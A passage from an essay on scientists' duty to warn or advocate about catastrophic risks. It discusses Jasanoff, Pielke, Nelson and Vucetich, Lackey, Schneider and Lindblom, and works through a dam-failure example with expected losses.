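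Jasanoff wants the boundaries around expert forums to pass "democratic tests of balance and fair representation", a condition that many committees would fail. In her own study of American science advisers, which Roussos quotes, she found that ordinary people took little part in advisory committees, that cross-examination was almost unknown, and that members seldom discussed alternatives in detail. Such a committee could narrow the options without settling anything, because the people it left out would have no reason to accept the result.

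The Kyoto Protocol is a harder case for Jasanoff. Pielke complained that climate scientists embraced the treaty too eagerly when their knowledge could have supported many other policies. Jasanoff answers that a treaty is only the start of international cooperation, and that it keeps governments talking while they revise its terms. On this view, scientists could support Kyoto to keep the United States in the negotiations. This is a respectable reason, but it comes from the study of treaties, not climate science, so a climatologist who backs Kyoto on those grounds ought to say so.

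Jasanoff proposes instead that expert advisers be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the limits of their information and their uncertainty. Pielke could reply that she has described a careful science arbiter. Such an engineer would tell the town council that the dam's chance of failing is between 7% and 15%, and explain why other engineers might put it higher. That would help the council, but someone would still have to suggest lowering the water level.

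### The argument for a duty

Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, collected the published arguments for and against advocacy and rewrote each as a set of premises and a conclusion. Michael Nelson is a philosopher and John Vucetich studies wolves. They rejected most of the arguments on both sides. One that they thought largely sound applies directly to warnings of catastrophe:

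1. If scientists fail to advocate, great social harm could result.
2. All citizens have an obligation to advocate, as well as they can, against great social harm.
3. Scientists are citizens.
4. Therefore scientists have an obligation to advocate against great social harm.

They add that scientists probably have a greater obligation than most people, because scientists understand the facts better. Sherwood Rowland reasoned similarly about the ozone layer. He campaigned against the chemicals before he knew for certain what they would do, because he thought the possible consequences were too severe for him to do nothing.

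The first premise is true only if the scientist's advocacy would make a difference, which depends on how neglected the danger is. In the dam example, the expected loss is 80 if the council reinforces the dam and 100 if it does nothing, so persuading it to reinforce is worth 20. The first engineer to speak might raise the chance that the council acts by 30 percentage points, which is worth 6. The eleventh to say the same thing might raise it by one point, which is worth 0.2. If each engineer would lose time and trust worth 1 by campaigning, the first should speak but the eleventh need not.

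The second premise moves too quickly from preventing harm to promoting a policy. Nelson and Vucetich define advocacy as promoting, developing or even assessing policy positions. But a scientist can often help prevent a disaster by raising an alarm and leaving the remedy to others. Justifying a recommendation requires further premises about the remedy's costs and effects, and a scientist who gets those wrong could make matters worse. The argument therefore supports a duty to warn more strongly than a duty to recommend. The duty to recommend becomes stronger if officials hear the alarm and nobody proposes a remedy.

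An article in Undark describes a more urgent version of the argument, in which global warming is like a house on fire and people should do everything they can to put it out. The comparison makes the remedy look easier than it is, because everyone knows that water puts out most house fires and the neighbours lose little by fetching it.

Nelson and Vucetich prefer a broader argument based on citizenship. They say good citizens are obliged to advocate as well as they can because society gains from it, and that the demands of scientific work only occasionally override this obligation. This would make advocacy an ordinary duty, whether or not a catastrophe threatens. They call the premise about good citizens uncontroversial, but many people think a good citizen need only vote and obey the law. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, whom Alvarez quotes, says scientists have a right to advocate for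 anything they want, or for nothing.

Some scientists hope to avoid deciding whether to advocate by staying neutral. Nelson and Vucetich argue that silence usually supports whichever policy the most powerful people already favour, and they compare neutrality about environmental abuse to neutrality about child abuse. They are right that silence has effects. But everyone who opposes child abuse knows which side to take, whereas a scientist who can't tell whether deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would make war more likely also can't tell which side silence helps.

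### Lackey's objection

Roussos reports that Robert Lackey, a former deputy director of the US Environmental Protection Agency's national laboratory, regards value-laden science in policy advice as a kind of corruption. He counts even accidental support for a policy as advocacy. He doubts that "scientific independence and credibility can survive over the long term" once policy preferences become established in the core of science.

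The damage is clearest when officials count the same concern twice. Jasanoff described scientists whom the Environmental Protection Agency had asked to assess a pesticide's safety. They began to consider which alternatives would remain if the agency banned it, and whether one ban would lead to others. Those are sensible questions for the agency, but if the answers influenced the scientists' finding on safety, the agency would unknowingly count the drawbacks of a ban in that finding and then count them again in its own decision.

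In the dam example, an engineer who worries that draining the reservoir would ruin the farmers might likewise report the chance of failure as 5% instead of 10%. The expected loss would then appear to be 50 from doing nothing and 55 from reinforcing. The council would do nothing, although reinforcing was the best option at the true 10% and would not have hurt the farmers.

An engineer who reported 10% and then argued openly for the farmers would avoid this mistake. Much of Lackey's objection is to preferences that scientists hide or don't notice, which Pielke also condemns. But a scientist who states a preference openly may still have let it influence the research. Simberloff, Turner and colleagues take a position between the two camps in *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation*. They believe that advocacy by scientists is essential for conservation, but are troubled by research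 that serves an agenda.

Lackey also fears that advocacy will damage scientists' credibility. Nelson and Vucetich answer that scientific credibility depends on the judgement of other scientists, who can tell good work from bad. They doubt that any colleague thinks less of Vucetich's technical work on wolves because he has also argued for a particular reading of the US Endangered Species Act. The chemist Linus Pauling did lose credibility by promoting vitamin C as a cure-all, but they blame the poor case he made, not the advocacy itself. This is a good defence of advocates' research, but it is less help to scientists giving a warning, because they have to persuade officials and voters. The experiments on public trust found that some kinds of advocacy slightly reduce trust in a scientist.

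The British climate scientist Tamsin Edwards doubts that openness works even in conversation, because she says audiences routinely ignore a scientist's statement that what follows is only an opinion. Schmidt thinks silence is worse, because people will then decide for themselves what a scientist's values are. Both claims are about how audiences behave, so an experiment could test them.

Andrew Rosenberg, who had worked on fisheries as both a scientist and a policymaker, reviewed Pielke's *The Honest Broker* in 2007 and found its view of advocates "excessively disparaging". He agreed that scientists often achieve most as honest brokers. But in his experience, most scientists who advocate do so because of convictions that come from their work, much as they argue for their interpretation of a result. He thought it was too easy to dismiss an opinion by calling its author an advocate, and wanted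 people to weigh the evidence whoever presented it.

Sagan only partly fits this description, since he wanted arms control before he had any results on nuclear winter. Rosenberg's advice still applies to him, because a calculation is right or wrong whatever its author wants. But it is advice for people who can check the calculation. A voter who can't check it has to judge the source, and may reasonably ask what an advocate wanted before the research began.

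### Knowing the danger and knowing the remedy

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who later sat on the National Academies' nuclear war committee, co-chaired work on the IPCC's 2007 report. When asked what people should do about its findings, she declined to answer. She said that was a choice for society, and that science serves society best "by refraining from going beyond its expertise".

Alvarez gives an example of experts who had too much influence on policy. Daniel Sarewitz argues that scientific experts and industry largely shaped American nuclear power, and that the public had little say. The country got reactors that were needlessly expensive and so unpopular that building more became politically impossible. Knowing about reactors didn't help the experts judge what the public would accept living beside.

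Nelson and Vucetich consider a general form of this objection, that scientists don't know enough about all the issues a policy involves. They answer that policymaking draws on many fields, and that it would be unfair to let scientists supply some of the premises and then exclude them from the discussion. This is a persuasive argument for letting scientists take part. Hardly anyone understands every part of a climate treaty, so a rule that only complete experts may speak would silence economists and ministers too. But the argument doesn't give others a reason to defer to scientists. An engineer may have views on irrigation, but the council should give them no more weight than anyone else's.

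Their remedy is to set out a recommendation as an argument, so that people can see what each part depends on. The engineer could write:

1. The dam has a 10% chance of failing, and reinforcing it would halve that chance (my own calculation).
2. Reinforcing would cost 30 (the builder's estimate).
3. A failure would cost 1,000 (the town surveyor's estimate of the damage, plus a judgement about how much the deaths matter).
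4. The council should choose the option with the lowest expected loss (a value judgement).
5. Therefore the council should reinforce the dam.

A councillor more cautious than the engineer can reject the fourth line and accept the others. Nelson and Vucetich call advocacy "justified" when the advocate presents the argument this clearly and thoroughly. They admit that facts and values won't always separate neatly, but a mistake in such a list is at least easy to find.

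They also ask advocates to be "transparent", by which they mean that advocates should admit to their position and defend it with arguments they think are sound, rather than ones that seem more likely to work. The AI groups that left specific risks out of their joint submission for tactical reasons come close to breaking this rule, even though they openly supported regulation.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

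A scientist cannot set out a numbered argument in a ten-second television interview. Stephen Schneider, who had helped to lower estimates of the severity of nuclear winter in 1986 and often spoke in public about climate change, described the difficulty to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that scientists promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support and therefore a great deal of media coverage. He concluded that they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts.

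Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant being both.

Opponents often quoted Schneider's remark about scary scenarios without its ending. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, attributed to him the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon then admitted that the quotation was wrong. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, because nobody gets enough airtime to be fully honest or fully effective. By honest he meant giving every caveat, and by effective he meant describing every plausible threat.

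Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind" concerns what scientists should leave out, and it doesn't permit them to say anything false. But his wording invited trouble, because a "balance" between honesty and effectiveness sounds as if scientists must give up some honesty. A better sentence often makes that trade unnecessary. "The dam could collapse and kill thousands" leaves out the odds, and "The dam will probably hold" leaves out the deaths. "There's a one-in-ten chance that the dam will collapse, and thousands of people live below it" covers both and takes about five seconds to say.

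Schneider recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also advised scientists to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He said they should warn audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions. In his view, scientists who give odds should also explain the basis for them and say whether the odds are objective or subjective. This matters a great deal for nuclear war and AI, where many probabilities are personal judgements.

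He later reduced his advice to three rules: "Know thy audience. Know thyself. Know thy stuff." *Know Thy Policy Audience* (2013), from COMPASS, an organisation that trains scientists to communicate, also reports his view that scientists who stay out of the fray are "just passing the buck". In a companion article, *Know Thy Role (and Thy Bias)* (2013), knowing yourself includes knowing which role you are playing and how it affects your bias.

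In *Advocating Science*, Cullenward writes that Schneider liked to ask his students whether "scientist-advocate" was an oxymoron. Cullenward, who studied both energy and law, explains that a lawyer has a duty to a client, while a scientist has a duty to the truth. Even scientists who only want to correct the record can end up in a fight that looks political. Cullenward once joined Schneider and others in challenging a think tank whose policy claims about energy efficiency went beyond the published evidence. Their objections were so technical that reporters struggled to follow them, and the think tank portrayed their requests for evidence as attacks on its character.

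### The thoughtful partisan

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought no policy analyst could be neutral, because nobody has the time, the information or the value-free outlook to work out what is best for everyone. He wanted analysts to become "thoughtful partisans", who admit that their work serves some people's interests and values more than others'. Dotson explains that a thoughtful partisan looks for a step that opponents could also accept, whereas an issue advocate wants one policy to win.

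| | Takes a side? | Effect on the options | In the case of the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue advocate** | Yes | Narrows them | Campaigns to drain the reservoir |
| **Honest broker** | No | Clarifies or widens them | Compares draining, reinforcing and lowering the water |
| **Thoughtful partisan** | Yes | Looks for ones that opponents can accept | Would like to drain the reservoir, but works out with the farmers how far the water can fall before crops suffer |

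Lindblom called the wider process "mutual adjustment", in which groups with different aims change their positions as they deal with each other, sometimes without any official decision. Dotson's main example is the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some firms had begun to give up these chemicals under public pressure, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerant that didn't contain them. By the time governments agreed on a ban, less was at stake and more people supported it.

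Massachusetts applies the same idea through its Toxics Use Reduction Institute, which helps firms find safer chemicals that they can afford. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, but fees alone might tempt them to hide what they use or switch to an equally dangerous substitute. The institute's scientists don't first have to prove exactly how harmful each substance is, and some firms that might have fought a ban have come to support the move to safer chemicals.

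A thoughtful advocate can also do some of an honest broker's work. Garrard and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, agree with Pielke that widening the policy options is important, but argue that scientists can do this while openly stating which policy they prefer.

Dotson admits that mutual adjustment tends to produce small steps, though he points out that decades of radical demands on climate change have rarely produced large ones. Small steps suit some dangers better than others. Each toxic chemical that a factory stops using does some good by itself, but a pause in AI development might achieve very little if only half the leading companies observe it.

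Bargaining also favours groups with more resources. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom himself came to believe that corporations have far more money, knowledge and connections than other groups, and that governments listen to them because high unemployment loses elections. In California, bargaining produced an AI law, but with concessions. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener won passage of SB 53 without two of the earlier bill's most disputed parts.

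### Rules for open advocates

Most of these writers, including several who disagree about how much scientists should advocate, would accept four rules:

- **Say which role you are playing.** Pielke, Schmidt and Rosenberg all want scientists to separate what they have found from what they want as citizens.
- **State the values behind a recommendation.** In a 2010 lecture in Schneider's memory, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer told colleagues to make clear when they were speaking about their values, according to *Michael Oppenheimer delivers American Geophysical Union’s first Stephen Schneider Lecture* (2010).
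- **Admit uncertainty and don't exaggerate.** Jasanoff and Schneider both insist on the first part, and Oppenheimer put the second memorably: "The truth is bad enough".
- **Let people check the reasoning.** Nelson and Vucetich would set out the premises, and Schneider would publish a longer version.

Writers on the subject disagree about whether scientists have a duty to advocate. Nelson and Vucetich say they do, and so does the climate scientist Michael Mann, who thinks it would be irresponsible to stay silent about so grave a threat. Schmidt regards advocacy as a right, and Lackey and Edwards would mostly avoid it. The case for a duty to recommend a policy, and not only to warn, is strongest when the danger is grave, few others are speaking, and the scientist can defend each premise or name someone who can. It is much weaker when a government has appointed the scientist to give neutral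 advice on the same question, because officials would lose that advice.

Another dispute is whether scientists should use their professional standing when they advocate. One writer whom Nelson and Vucetich quote thinks they should advocate only as "plain citizens", without using their professional access and influence. Nelson and Vucetich reply that this is like asking philanthropists to support a cause without spending money on it. The comparison is less helpful than they suppose, since many people worry about the political influence of the rich. A scientist's knowledge also differs from their prestige. Knowledge improves the debate because others can examine it and use it, but prestige may only persuade them to stop asking questions. An engineer who campaigns about the dam should bring the calculations, but being an engineer is not a reason to put the town's safety ahead of the farmers'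 crops.

The writers also differ over how far to compromise. Lindblom's partisan would accept a lower water level if the farmers agreed to it, while an advocate who believed that only an empty reservoir was safe would keep campaigning. The better choice depends partly on how much danger remains after the compromise. Lowering the water would cut the dam's chance of failure from 10% to 2%. An advocate who rejects that compromise in the hope of reaching zero leaves the town with a 10% risk for as long as the argument lasts.
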